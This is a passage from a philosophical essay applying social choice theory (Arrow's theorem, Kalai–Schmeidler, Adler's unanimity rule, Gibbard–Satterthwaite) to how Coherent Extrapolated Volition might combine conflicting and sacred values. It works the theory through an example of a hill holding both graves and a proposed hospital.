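A list for the woman who won't break her oath even to stop five others from breaking theirs could begin with the number of oaths she breaks herself. But this would still let her break one oath today to avoid breaking five next year, which a strict side constraint forbids. Her list would have to distinguish the oath she is about to break from those she might break later, so it would change from day to day.

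Gustafsson suggests that a preference is a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them. On that account, someone who refuses to compare, in Katsafanas's sense, could still have complete preferences and a utility function that represents them. An AI that deduced this function without asking her might predict all her choices correctly, but it would have made on her behalf a comparison she refuses to make.

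## Arrow's theorem and what extrapolation changes in it

When people still disagree after reflection, an obvious way to combine their rankings is to take a majority vote on each pair of options. This method fails in the hill example. If we leave Dara aside for now, the options K, M and H are each somebody's first choice.

| Comparison | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| K or M | Amina and Boris prefer K | Chitra prefers M |
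| M or H | Amina and Chitra prefer M | Boris prefers H |
| H or K | Boris and Chitra prefer H | Amina prefers K |

Majorities rank K above M, M above H, and H above K, although each of the three people has a consistent ranking. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Dara can't break this cycle, because Dara would add to the existing majority for K over M and abstain from the other two votes.

With a cycle, the result depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets that order decides what happens to the hill. If the group votes on K and M first and then puts the winner against H, H wins. If it starts with M and H, K wins, and if it starts with H and K, M wins.

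### Arrow's conditions

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule would do better. Earlier theorists had examined particular rules, but Arrow listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules met them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in the form that later became standard. They apply to an aggregation rule F:

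| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | F accepts every possible profile of complete, transitive rankings |
| Ordering | The collective ranking is always complete and transitive |
| Pareto condition | If everyone ranks x above y, so does F |
| Independence | If each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, F ranks x and y the same way in both |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose every strict preference F adopts in every profile, whatever the others prefer |

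Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options. Majority voting meets every condition except Ordering. Arrow called the conditions value judgements, not self-evident truths, so anyone who rejects one of them can avoid the theorem's conclusion.

### How power shrinks to one person

The proof assumes that a rule meets the first four conditions and shows that it has a dictator. A group is "decisive" if F ranks any x above any y whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them. The group containing everybody is decisive by the Pareto condition. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) gives a short version of the argument, which uses two lemmas.

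1. *Power over one pair spreads to every pair.* Suppose F ranks x above y when all the members of a group do and everyone else ranks y above x. Take a third option, z, and a profile in which the members rank x ≻ y ≻ z and everyone else ranks y above both x and z. F then ranks x above y by supposition and y above z by the Pareto condition, so by transitivity it ranks x above z. The non-members may have ranked x and z in any way at all. By Independence, F therefore ranks x above z whenever the members do. Repeating the argument with other options extends the group's power to every pair.
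2. *A decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group.* Suppose Amina and Boris together are decisive, and take the rankings that they and Chitra have in the hill case. Amina and Boris both put K above M, so F does too. Ordering requires F to compare K with H. If F ranks K above H, it sides with Amina against both Boris and Chitra, and by the first lemma Amina alone is decisive. If F doesn't rank K above H, then H is at least as good as K, which is better than M, so F ranks H above M. Only Boris thinks that, so Boris alone is decisive.

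The second lemma applies the same argument to larger groups, with a group of people in each of the three roles. Applying it repeatedly, starting with the group of everybody, eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator. The profile that produced a cycle under majority voting thus causes the same problem for every non-dictatorial rule that meets the other conditions. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a more abstract version, in which the decisive groups form an ultrafilter, and every ultrafilter on a finite set includes a group with a single member.

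### Whether reflection would narrow the range of profiles

Arrow assumed Universal domain because someone who chooses a rule before learning what people prefer needs one that works for any profile of preferences. The designers of CEV would be in that position, because they would have to write the procedure before running it. They might still know enough about reflection to rule out some profiles.

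Arrow's theorem holds even if people agree about a great deal. The usual proofs need only three options that people might rank in any order, so agreement that some other option is worst doesn't avoid the result. Majority voting could work without everyone converging. If more than half of the population always ended up with the same ranking, majority voting would return that ranking, but the minority would lose every vote, including votes on whatever it held sacred.

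People's disagreements can also follow a pattern. In the encyclopedia's example, three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm, with hot as second best. Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes porridge less the further it is from that temperature in either direction. Rankings that fit a common scale in this way are "single-peaked". Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of people have single-peaked rankings, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the winner is the median of the voters' favourites, which for the bears is warm porridge.

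This result can fail if the number of people is even, because votes can tie. To fix this, Hervé Moulin proposed in 1980 adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking. Someone would have to choose that ranking, though it would seldom affect the outcome in a population of billions.

In a single-peaked profile, the middle one of any three options is never anyone's least favourite of the three. Amina's least favourite among K, M and H is H, Boris's is M and Chitra's is K, so no option can go in the middle. The same is true of any profile with Condorcet's pattern, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If one arranges the plans by how much they disturb the graves, M falls between K and H, and only Boris's ranking doesn't fit. If he ranked M above K, every ranking would fit that scale, and M would beat both K and H. But he ranks K above M because he cares about lives, and K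 saves ten more.

Some political scientists think discussion makes rankings more nearly single-peaked, because people may come to agree on what the question is even if they still disagree about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that data from deliberative opinion polls, which record people's preferences before and after group discussion, are consistent with this, but that more evidence is needed. CEV would give people far more time for discussion than these polls do.

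Sacred values may well keep Amina and Boris disagreeing about whether the question is how to treat the dead or how many of the sick to save, even if they understand each other perfectly. A sacred value can also make the compromise the worst option. Someone who thought digging up the dead was a greater offence than building over them would rank K first, H second and M last, which doesn't fit the scale of disturbance either.

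A more radical reply is that extrapolation produces only one profile, so a rule for all the others is unnecessary. Ian Little and Paul Samuelson made this objection to Arrow long before anyone proposed CEV. Little saw no reason why the new collective ranking should bear any particular relation to the old one if people's tastes changed. In effect, this rejects Independence, the condition that links the results for different profiles.

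In 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single profile. They replaced Independence with the requirement that if exactly the same people favour x over y as favour z over w, the collective ranking must treat the two pairs alike. This requirement would forbid a rule from giving a plan extra protection because it concerned graves rather than car parks, so people with sacred values have good reason to reject it. But designers who see the profile before choosing a rule can also choose the result, which is a practical reason to choose the rule in advance.

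### Gaps, ties and unanimity

Arrow's theorem still applies once Dara takes part, even though universal domain covers only complete rankings. Dara's participation makes the rule's task harder. A rule that accepts rankings with gaps must also handle the profiles in which nobody has a gap, and Arrow's proof applies to those as before. Ordering would also require the rule to compare K with H even if all four people refused to, as Dara does.

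Ordering is therefore a natural condition to weaken. One can keep the collective ranking complete but require transitivity only for "better than", not for "equally good". Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, notes that the first lemma still holds under this weaker requirement, but the second needs full transitivity. One person then no longer has to hold all the power, but Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that an oligarchy still does. Its members decide any question on which they all agree, and each can veto a collective ranking that goes against her. Everyone has this veto if the oligarchy includes everyone. Dropping completeness instead allows rules that rank two options only when everyone agrees on how to rank them.

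Extrapolation makes the Pareto condition easier to accept. The standard objection to the condition concerns people who agree only because they are mistaken, such as two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Once both know the odds, at least one of them will no longer want to fight. But people can still agree for conflicting moral reasons after extrapolation, as Amina and Boris do in preferring K to M.

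The non-dictatorship condition can exclude harmless rules if the range of profiles is narrow. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Zelig and that neighbor always form a majority, so majority rule always matches Zelig's preferences, which technically makes Zelig a dictator. People who grow up together in an extrapolation might include some conformists like Zelig, and their power would be no cause for concern.

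### Independence when minds can be read

Most familiar ways of counting ranked votes violate Independence. With four options, for example, the Borda count gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second place, and so on. K, M and H each receive nine points from Amina, Boris and Chitra, and W receives three. If Boris moved W from last place to second, H would keep its nine points, but K and M would fall to eight. H would then rank above K, although nobody had changed how they ranked H against K.

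Arrow defended Independence partly by arguing that we can observe people's preferences only among available options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't support the whole condition, which also excludes preferences about other options that are available. The rubbish tip is one of these, and people's opinions of it are as easy to observe as any others. *Individual and Social Welfare: A Bayesian Perspective* (Pearce 2021) blames the condition on economists' unreflective use of logical positivism, a philosophy that distrusts statements nobody can test by observation. The argument from observation is even weaker for CEV, because CEV would model people's minds and could work out what they think of options nobody will ever offer them.

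Independence also discards useful information. In *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, Saari traces Arrow's result to the fact that when a rule treats each pair separately, its output can't depend on whether people's preferences are transitive. Suppose two people each prefer K to M, M to H and H to K, and a third has the reverse preferences. The votes on each pair would be the same as on the hill. A cycle would fairly summarize what those three people think, but Amina, Boris and Chitra each have transitive preferences.

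If we give up the condition, as the Borda count does, adding a slightly worse version of one option can change the winner. Let K⁻ be the same as K except that the clinics save 59 lives a year instead of 60, and suppose Chitra ranks it just below K. Nobody would choose K⁻ over K. Yet when K⁻ is added to the list, first place becomes worth five points, and K scores 12, H scores 11 and M scores 10, so K wins what had been a tie. Arrow's condition concerns changes of opinion about a fixed list, and this example changes the list. But an AI that surveyed possible futures would have to decide which of them counted as separate options, and under the Borda count that decision could determine the winner.

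### Strengths of preference

Arrow's framework takes only rankings from each person, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A machine that could read minds might also learn how strongly each person prefers one plan to another. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), posted on the forum LessWrong as lukeprog, Luke Muehlhauser argued that this information would free CEV from the theorem. He cited neuroscience findings that, in his view, showed that the brain encodes preferences on a cardinal scale, which records their strength as well as their order. He held that the scale had a natural unit, action potentials per second, the rate at which neurons fire.

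Wei Dai replied that few people regarded Arrow's theorem as the main obstacle. Economists already describe people by von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which include information about how strong preferences are. But multiplying all of a person's utilities by a hundred, or adding ten to each, doesn't change her preferences, so the open problem is how to put different people's utilities on one scale. Dai thought it morally indefensible to use whatever scale each person's brain uses. Muehlhauser answered that he didn't know how to solve that problem and that his post was only about Arrow's theorem.

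Amartya Sen had proved in 1970 that the two issues can't be separated in this way. If utilities measure strength within each person but can't be compared between people, Arrow's impossibility remains. Comparing how well off people are, or how much they gain and lose, removes it. Muehlhauser's firing rates would therefore escape the theorem only if a given rate meant the same thing for everyone. If Boris's neurons fired faster than Amina's, he would count for more without a clear reason.

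Other commenters doubted that firing rates measured the right thing. Kaj Sotala suspected that the claims about the brain were oversimplified and urged Muehlhauser to submit them to a journal. Scott Alexander worried that the claims described something closer to wanting, whereas CEV should start from something closer to approving. This distinction matters for sacred values because a person may approve of a duty she feels little urge to carry out.

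People could give a more modest kind of extra information by grading each plan excellent, good, poor or terrible, and the rule could rank plans by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this rule satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades. But it works only if people mean the same thing by each grade. Amina might call H terrible because of the graves, and Boris might call K terrible because of the forty people it fails to save. The rule would treat the two grades as the same, which again compares people.

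### The Kalai–Schmeidler theorem

A LessWrong post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), replied to Muehlhauser that strengths of preference would not help, and cited a theorem from economics. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, considered rules that take a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function from each person and return one for society, where only the pattern of each person's utilities has meaning and not their scale or zero point. They proved that, with enough options, any such rule is a dictatorship if it respects unanimity and meets two further conditions:

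- *Cardinal independence*: society's utilities for any subset of the options depend only on people's utilities for that subset.
- *Continuity*: a small change in people's utilities causes only a small change in society's.

Without continuity, the impossibility disappears. The post concluded that CEV must model human preferences without a continuity axiom, and gave the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory as an example of what to avoid. But the post confuses two conditions with the same name. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom concerns one person's preferences between lotteries, and Amina violates it when she refuses to risk the graves at any odds. Schmeidler and Kalai's condition applies to the rule that combines people's preferences, so the impossibility doesn't come from everyone having continuous preferences.

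Yudkowsky asked in the comments what would go wrong if one simply added everyone's utilities, and why he should care. Qiaochu Yuan and another commenter, Nisan, answered that adding requires a common scale and that the obvious ways of choosing one violate cardinal independence. Suppose each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Boris's scores follow the number of lives saved, and Chitra's are invented:

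| | K | M | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Chitra | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 |

M wins narrowly. Now remove W, which both of them rank last, and rescale what is left:

| | K | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chitra | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 |

Without the rubbish tip as an option, H wins, although neither person has changed their mind. Including the tip had made Boris's preference for H over M look half as strong.

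Fixing everyone's scale permanently would prevent this reversal, as Yuan pointed out, but would create a risk of "utility monsters", people whose utilities are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. Yuan also thought that John Harsanyi's theorem about adding utilities was more relevant to CEV than Arrow's.

Yudkowsky was not very worried about losing independence. He observed that theorems like Arrow's often depend on it and that rules that seem morally sensible often violate it. His example was an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend on the outcomes they want. He thought people should be able to pay to prevent an outcome as well as to bring one about, so removing an option that wasn't going to win could properly change what others have to pay.

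Continuity seems harder for CEV to give up, because the procedure would only estimate people's utilities, and without continuity a tiny error about one person could greatly alter the result. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* reports a related impossibility that doesn't use independence. With a finite number of choices, no continuous rule can both treat everyone alike and respect unanimity. However, Yuan and Nisan questioned whether Schmeidler and Kalai measured small changes in preferences correctly. Schmeidler and Kalai's measure rescales everyone's utilities, so a person with no preferences is far from someone with extremely faint ones. The theorem might not hold under a measure that treated the two as close.

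### Strategic voting

Under the Borda count, Boris has a reason to lie. If he reports his ranking honestly, K, M and H tie, and he may not get H. If he falsely ranks the rubbish tip second, H wins outright. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. Suppose a rule accepts every profile of complete rankings, always picks a single winner, and has at least three options that can each win in some profile. Then either the rule has a dictator or there is a profile in which someone can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) proves this using decisive groups, much as in a proof of Arrow's theorem.

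Borda reportedly replied to such complaints that his scheme was intended for honest people. A procedure that read preferences directly would prevent misreporting, so Boris couldn't pretend to like rubbish tips. Eckersley suggests that Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems, because it results from the need to give people an incentive to be truthful and from the lack of comparisons between people. He is right about the comparisons, but truthfulness isn't among Arrow's conditions, and the preferences of Amina, Boris and Chitra produce a cycle even when all three are honest.

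People could also cheat in ways that mind-reading wouldn't prevent. The LessWrong user roystgnr pointed out that people able to modify themselves could multiply their utilities by a hundred, which would change none of their decisions but give them far more weight in a sum. Yuan imagined someone brainwashing a group of people into utility monsters. Extrapolating only people as they were before anyone knew of the plan would stop the crudest schemes. Parents have always done something similar by raising their children to feel strongly about a cause, often without thinking of it as strategy.

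Extrapolation could even bring strategic voting back. If people may choose how they are extrapolated, a well-informed Boris who knew the rule might ask the procedure to make him fond of rubbish tips. The extrapolated negotiators in Tarleton's variant could also bluff, unless they could read one another's minds. The common reassurance that strategic voting can be too hard for ordinary voters to work out wouldn't apply to people extrapolated to think much faster.

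### How much of CEV the theorem reaches

The 2013 post suggested that Arrow's theorem might be one of the strongest objections to CEV. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, say the theorem shows at most that one can't combine a group's preferences while ranking each pair of options only by how people rank that pair. They call it incorrect to read the theorem, as many people have, as a proof that nobody can combine a group's preferences at all. The theorem rules out a version of CEV that uses only people's rankings, always produces a complete collective ranking, and satisfies Independence and the Pareto condition. Yudkowsky's version differs because it needs more than rankings, since it gives strong feelings more weight than weak ones, and because it doesn't guarantee a complete ranking, since it allows for the possibility that humanity wants nothing coherent.

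The theorem also concerns the collective ranking, not what an AI does with it. For example, an AI could keep the rubbish off the hill without ranking K, M and H. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of methods that train language models on people's judgements, similarly observes that the trained model's behaviour is what finally matters.

Giving up Independence would not be enough if the procedure had to choose among K, M and H. Replacing K with M, M with H and H with K throughout the profile turns Amina's ranking into Chitra's, Chitra's into Boris's and Boris's into Amina's, so the set of rankings is unchanged. Any rule that uses only rankings and treats people alike and plans alike must therefore rate K, M and H equally good if it ranks them at all, as the Borda count does. Dara's preference for K over M breaks this symmetry but does not compare H with either.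 To choose between the hospital and the graves, the procedure needs information that the rankings leave out.

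## Ranking only what everyone agrees on

Rankings alone can't settle whether the hill should have a hospital or keep its graves, but a procedure could leave those plans unranked. Adler drops Arrow's requirement that the collective ranking be complete. In his "quasi-Arrovian" framework, the advisors' rankings and the collective ranking may have gaps but must be transitive. Adler proves that with three or more options, only one aggregation rule meets a short list of axioms.

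### Adler's axioms

Most of Adler's reasons for the axioms come from the ideal-advisor view itself, on which the advisors' idealised preferences determine the moral facts.

One axiom is the ordinary Pareto condition, which Adler calls weak Pareto. If every advisor thinks x is better than y, then x is better, because on this view there is no further fact that they could all be mistaken about. Adler notes that the axiom would be doubtful if God's ranking determined the moral facts, since everyone might then disagree with God. A believer with that view could still accept the axiom as a rule for what an AI should do, though not as an account of what is right.

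Another axiom, intermediate Pareto, covers cases where some people are indifferent. It requires that if every advisor finds x at least as good as y, the collective ranking must also place x at least as high as y. Suppose there is a fifth option for the hill, N, which is to do nothing, leaving the hill untouched, the money in the bank, and the sick without new care. Boris thinks N and the rubbish tip are equally good, because neither saves anyone. The other three prefer N because it spares the graves. The collective ranking must therefore place N at least as high as the tip. Adler argues that any other verdict would contradict everyone, since nobody prefers the tip and nobody finds the two non-comparable.

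He admits that some readers may see a kind of disagreement here and want to leave the pair unranked. A theorist who requires only that options come out equal when every advisor finds them equal could also use other rules. Under one such rule, an option is better only if every advisor strictly prefers it, so Boris's indifference would be enough to leave N and the tip unranked.

Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if advisors swap rankings. If their preferences were only evidence of some independent moral truth, a few advisors might be better judges and deserve more weight. But Adler thinks that preferences that make up the moral facts should all count equally.

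Adler defends Independence by appealing to how people talk about morality. Suppose a government compares a policy that makes people happier but limits their choices with one that does the reverse. It would be odd if the answer depended on whether the government was also considering a policy on public health. He makes this claim only about which of two options is better, since which option is best, or right, does depend on what else is available.

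The rule must also handle every profile, or combination of rankings, that idealised advisors could actually have. Some choices allow few profiles. If three options differ only in whether nobody, ten babies or 100,000 babies suffer torture, it is hard to believe any idealised advisor would prefer the last. But if one option causes non-fatal injuries, another a loss of liberty and a third pain, people already disagree about which is worst, and any combination of rankings seems possible. Adler's theorem concerns choices of this second kind, where universal domain holds and covers incomplete rankings.

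Little and Samuelson thought that only the preference profile people actually have should matter. Adler replies that a law connecting preferences with moral facts should also cover what would be better if the preferences were different, just as the laws of chemistry cover what would happen if someone dropped a packet of salt into water, even if nobody ever does.

### Why only the unanimity rule survives

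The surviving rule is the unanimity rule:

x ≽ y if and only if x ≽ₖ y for every advisor k.

Two options are equally good if every advisor finds them equally good. One is better than another if at least one advisor prefers it and every other advisor finds it at least as good. All other pairs are non-comparable, either because two advisors disagree about which is better or because at least one advisor has no ranking of the two.

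This rule meets the axioms, which is easy to check. To show that no other rule does, Adler builds on the lemma, from Arrow's proof, that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair.

1. *Each member of the smallest decisive group has a veto.* By weak Pareto, all the advisors together are decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group. Suppose Amina belongs to it and prefers K to H. Take a profile in which she and any members who agree with her rank K ≻ M ≻ H, the other members rank both K and H above M, and non-members rank M above both. Every member ranks K above M, so the rule does too. If it also ranked H at least as high as K, transitivity would put H above M. But only the members who don't share Amina's preference rank H above M, so they would be decisive without her, and the original group wouldn't be the smallest. The rule therefore can't rank H at least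 as high as K while Amina prefers K.
2. *The group includes everyone.* Two different groups can't both have these powers, because one could force a result that a member of the other vetoed. If the group left anyone out, Anonymity would give the same powers to another group of the same size.
3. *Pairs that people rank alike get the same verdict.* Suppose everyone ranks K against H just as they rank H against M, and the rule finds K ≽ H. Now suppose everyone came to think H and M equally good, without changing their minds about K and H. The rule would find H ∼ M, and so K ≽ M. Suppose instead that everyone thought K and H equally good and kept their original views about H and M. They would rank K against M exactly as in the previous case, so by Independence K ≽ M again. Since K ∼ H, it follows that H ≽ M, and Independence carries this back to the original profile.
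4. *A gap blocks a ranking too.* Suppose the rule found K ≽ H even though Dara had a gap there. Let everyone else rank K ≻ H ≻ M, while Dara ranks M above K and leaves H unranked against both. By the previous step, H ≽ M, so by transitivity K ≽ M. But Dara prefers M to K and has a veto, so this is impossible.

One option can therefore rank at least as high as another only if everyone finds it at least as good, and intermediate Pareto guarantees that it will if everyone does find it at least as good.

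Dara can block a ranking without opposing it, which may seem harsh, but treating gaps as abstentions can produce a cycle. Under that alternative, one option ranks above another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects. Suppose three people each rank only one pair of options. The first prefers K to M, the second M to H, and the third H to K. No two of them disagree about any pair, but the combined ranking would put K above M, M above H, and H above K.

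Adler's result needs at least three options. With only two, majority voting meets all the axioms as well.

### Consistency between different choices

Majority voting also meets the axioms for larger choices if reflection narrows the range of profiles enough, for instance if an odd number of advisors always have complete, single-peaked rankings. Adler rules out this exception with a further axiom, across-situation ranking consistency. If two choices have the same number of options, and their options can be paired so that every advisor ranks both sets in the same pattern, the axiom requires the two collective rankings to match under that pairing.

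Suppose that rankings of three kinds of porridge are always single-peaked, but that people might rank injury, loss of liberty and pain in any order. The theorem requires the unanimity rule for the three harms. Any pattern of rankings that could occur with the porridges could also occur with the harms, so consistency requires the unanimity rule for porridge as well. For each number of options from three up, a single choice with a universal domain is enough to impose the unanimity rule on every choice with that many options.

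Adler defends the axiom by arguing that only the advisors' preferences determine moral facts. A rule that treated graves differently from porridge would depend on other facts about the options. Amina might protest that the graves deserve different treatment, and Adler could answer that her preferences already reflect this. But her ranking of three plans shows only their order, and would be the same if she only mildly liked old graveyards.

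A theorist who drops Independence but keeps consistency can use the Borda count. One who also drops consistency can give each option a "moral utility number" from each advisor, which would hold more information than a ranking. Adler doubts that there is anything for these numbers to measure. It makes sense to say that curing Ron's headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would, but it would be strange to say that Ron should give to Oxfam instead of Greenpeace because this would make a bigger difference to his moral satisfaction. This argument has less force against CEV, which starts from all of a person's wishes, including the wish to be rid of headaches.

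Adler finds one argument for giving up Independence plausible. Combined with the other axioms, Independence leads to a rule under which options are non-comparable wherever people disagree. Someone who finds that unacceptable may reasonably decide that Independence is less compelling than it looked.

### A veto for everyone

Economists had already found similar vetoes. Gibbard published his oligarchy theorem in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), decades after proving it. In his version, disagreements among the oligarchs produce ties. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept full transitivity and allowed gaps in the collective ranking. He also found an oligarchy, but disagreements among its members produce gaps instead of ties.

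Suppose Amina and Boris are the oligarchs. Both rank K above M, but they disagree about how H compares with each. Gibbard's version makes H equal to both K and M even though K is better than M, which is the pattern Dara rejected. Weymark's version leaves H unranked against both, as Dara does.

The difference matters less when choosing what to do. No option beats K or H in either version, and Weymark shows that the two kinds of oligarchy always leave the same options unbeaten if no individual is indifferent between any of them. He also points out that sharing power more widely makes the ranking less complete. A dictator's ranking is nearly complete, but each added oligarch has a veto, which can leave more pairs of options unranked. Under anonymity, everyone is an oligarch, so the ranking has the most gaps.

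Weymark assumed that individuals have complete rankings, and Adler's theorem extends his result to people like Dara. Pini, Rossi and colleagues also allowed gaps in both individual and collective rankings in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (2009), and found that classical impossibility results such as Arrow's persist. Allowing gaps helps to avoid a dictator, but in Adler's framework everyone then has a veto.

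Weakening the demand for consistency further doesn't remove the vetoes. Blair and Pollak (1982) required only that "better than" never form a cycle, and kept Arrow's other conditions. They proved that when there are more options than people, somebody can veto some pairwise decisions, and that as the number of options grows, the share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100%. An AI comparing possible futures would have far more options than there are people.

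In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard calls this kind of oligarchy vastly unsatisfactory. If it is small, a few people rule, and he warns that if it includes everyone, decisions are "paralyzed by the slightest controversy" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins, *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, 2016).

Duddy and Piggins try to weaken the veto by letting collective preferences hold to a degree. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which x is better than y is roughly the share of people who prefer it. Among Amina, Boris and Chitra, K is better than M to degree two-thirds. Chitra's dissent keeps the degree below one but can't reduce it to zero. The rule works only with a lenient form of transitivity. Suppose half of the people rank H ≻ K ≻ M and the other half rank M ≻ H ≻ K. Then K is better than M, and M is better than H, to degree one-half, but K is better than H to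 degree zero. Duddy and Piggins prove that if transitivity forbids such results, the oligarchs regain their strong veto.

An AI would also need to know how high a degree justifies acting on a ranking. If the threshold were 60%, the cycle on the hill would return, because K over M, M over H, and H over K all hold to degree two-thirds.

### The rule on the hill

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Gap | Unanimity rule |
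|---|---|---|---|---|
| K and M | Amina, Boris, Dara | Chitra | | Unranked |
| K and H | Amina | Boris, Chitra | Dara | Unranked |
| M and H | Amina, Chitra | Boris | Dara | Unranked |
| K, M or H and W | All four | | | W is worse |

If Chitra left, K would rank above M, and H would remain unranked against both.

This rule treats Amina and Dara much better than the rules that need numbers. However many lives H would save, the collective ranking can't place it above K while Amina objects, and nobody has to set a rate at which lives make up for graves. Dara can leave some pairs of plans unranked. The rule ranks one plan above another only when nobody objects, just as Dara does so only when neither duty counts against it.

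But the rule protects Amina's sacred value only because it protects every preference of every person. Someone who would slightly prefer to see a hospital from his kitchen window could stop K from ranking above H, just as firmly as Amina stops H from ranking above K. Among eight billion people there may be one who would want a rubbish tip on the hill, and that person's veto would remove the only judgement the four people share.

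The ranking also gives little guidance. Weymark notes that any finite list contains at least one option that no other beats, so an AI could always avoid the options that everyone considers inferior. For the hill, this rules out the tip but leaves K, M and H, the same three options the argument started with.

### Blocking and steering

CEV doesn't require unanimity. Yudkowsky counts strength and clarity of feeling as well as numbers, so one person who loves rubbish tips couldn't stop the AI from protecting the hill. Where people's wishes don't cohere, as with pizza toppings, Arbital recommends leaving things alone. An AI that followed this advice could still prevent the disasters that nearly everyone rejects, even if people disagreed about other questions.

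Yudkowsky requires more consensus the more the AI would restrict humanity's possible futures, so ruling out a narrow range of futures takes less consensus than steering humanity into one. He also wants a consensus to be easier to defeat than to create. These rules suit people with sacred prohibitions, who mostly want certain things not to happen.

Arbital gives the example of a small minority who care strongly about animals. Since most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed, the minority's opposition should be enough to prevent it. Such blocking can end an existing practice, so it doesn't always favour the status quo. But the example depends on the majority not minding much, so the same reasoning wouldn't settle a dispute with people who believe God commands them to sacrifice animals.

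Arbital also suggests how to handle mild disagreements. Someone who can bring two people only one kind of juice would first look for one that both like. If there isn't one, they would toss a coin to decide whose preference to follow, then choose a juice that person likes and the other finds acceptable. This goes beyond leaving things alone, and it seems a sensible way to help. It offers little to Amina and Boris, since neither finds the other's first choice acceptable.

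### When leaving things alone is contested

Leaving the hill alone could mean choosing N, in which nobody builds anything. Suppose Chitra prefers clinics elsewhere to no new care. All four people then rank K above N, so doing nothing is worse than K even under the unanimity rule.

The AI might therefore start from whatever would happen without it and make only the changes that everyone accepts.

| What would happen without the AI | Changes everyone accepts |
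|---|---|
| Nobody does anything (N) | K |
| Builders put up the large hospital (H) | None |
| The council opens a rubbish tip (W) | K, M or H |

Amina gets her favourite plan in the first case and Boris gets his in the second, although everyone's values are the same in both. A builder who signed a contract before the AI was switched on could decide whose plan is chosen. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the outcome that follows if the parties don't agree, and the power to set it can give someone more influence than a vote.

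Inaction can also violate a sacred duty. Suppose Boris came to see rescuing the sick as sacred, like the rabbis who put saving a life before the Sabbath. An AI that respected Amina's "don't build over the dead" by doing nothing would violate his "don't leave the sick to die". Both are saying no to something, so listening more carefully to "no" favours neither.

Yudkowsky's test concerns how wide a range of futures a demand excludes, so it doesn't depend on the difference between acting and failing to act. If Boris insists on saving as many people as possible, he excludes everything except H. That demand is steering and needs broad agreement. If he asks only that the sick get some new care, he excludes only N and W. Amina's prohibition excludes M, H and W, so by this count she needs more support than Boris does for his second demand. But the count depends on which options are listed. If the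 list contained a thousand designs for a hospital over the graves, her prohibition would exclude nearly all the options. Yudkowsky gives no way to measure how wide a range of futures is.

The same problem would occur on a much larger scale. Yudkowsky thinks CEV should set a few background rules for the world instead of managing individual lives, and he gives ageing and death as an example of a present rule he would like to reverse. The AI would have to either end ageing or let it continue. If it let ageing continue, someone who considers saving life a sacred duty might see every death from old age as one the AI failed to prevent. If it ended ageing, someone who considers a natural lifespan part of God's plan might think it was steering humanity into a future God never intended.

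Infants pose a similar problem for people who want the AI to leave each person to their own wishes. Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating only an infant's own volition might never lead the infant to become a normal human adult, because the idea that infants should grow into adults comes from their parents and genes. Most people would probably want the AI to intervene. A strict libertarian might think intervention wrong, even though leaving the infant alone would also determine what kind of being it became.

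The best reply is that people can still decide the questions an AI leaves alone. They still eat if it stays out of a dispute about pizza, and the town can still vote on the hill. Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep options open where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't yet made. This is a good policy when waiting does little harm. On the hill, however, sixty more people die in each year of waiting than would die under K, and leaving the matter to the town gives the decision to whoever has power there.

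He also wants a young AI to stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down, when people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate. That is a sensible precaution against faulty extrapolation, but Amina and Boris aren't confused, so more work by the programmers wouldn't make them agree. A shutdown would leave them with whatever happened without the AI.

Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem in CEV itself. If changing the procedure required wide agreement, whatever the programmers wrote first would tend to stay. A requirement to compromise would be especially hard to remove, because removing it would itself require compromise. He therefore took the coherence rules out of the required starting procedure, and suggested that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite that procedure entirely. A large enough majority could then also abolish the rules that let a minority like Amina's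 block the hospital.

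## Adding up strengths of preference

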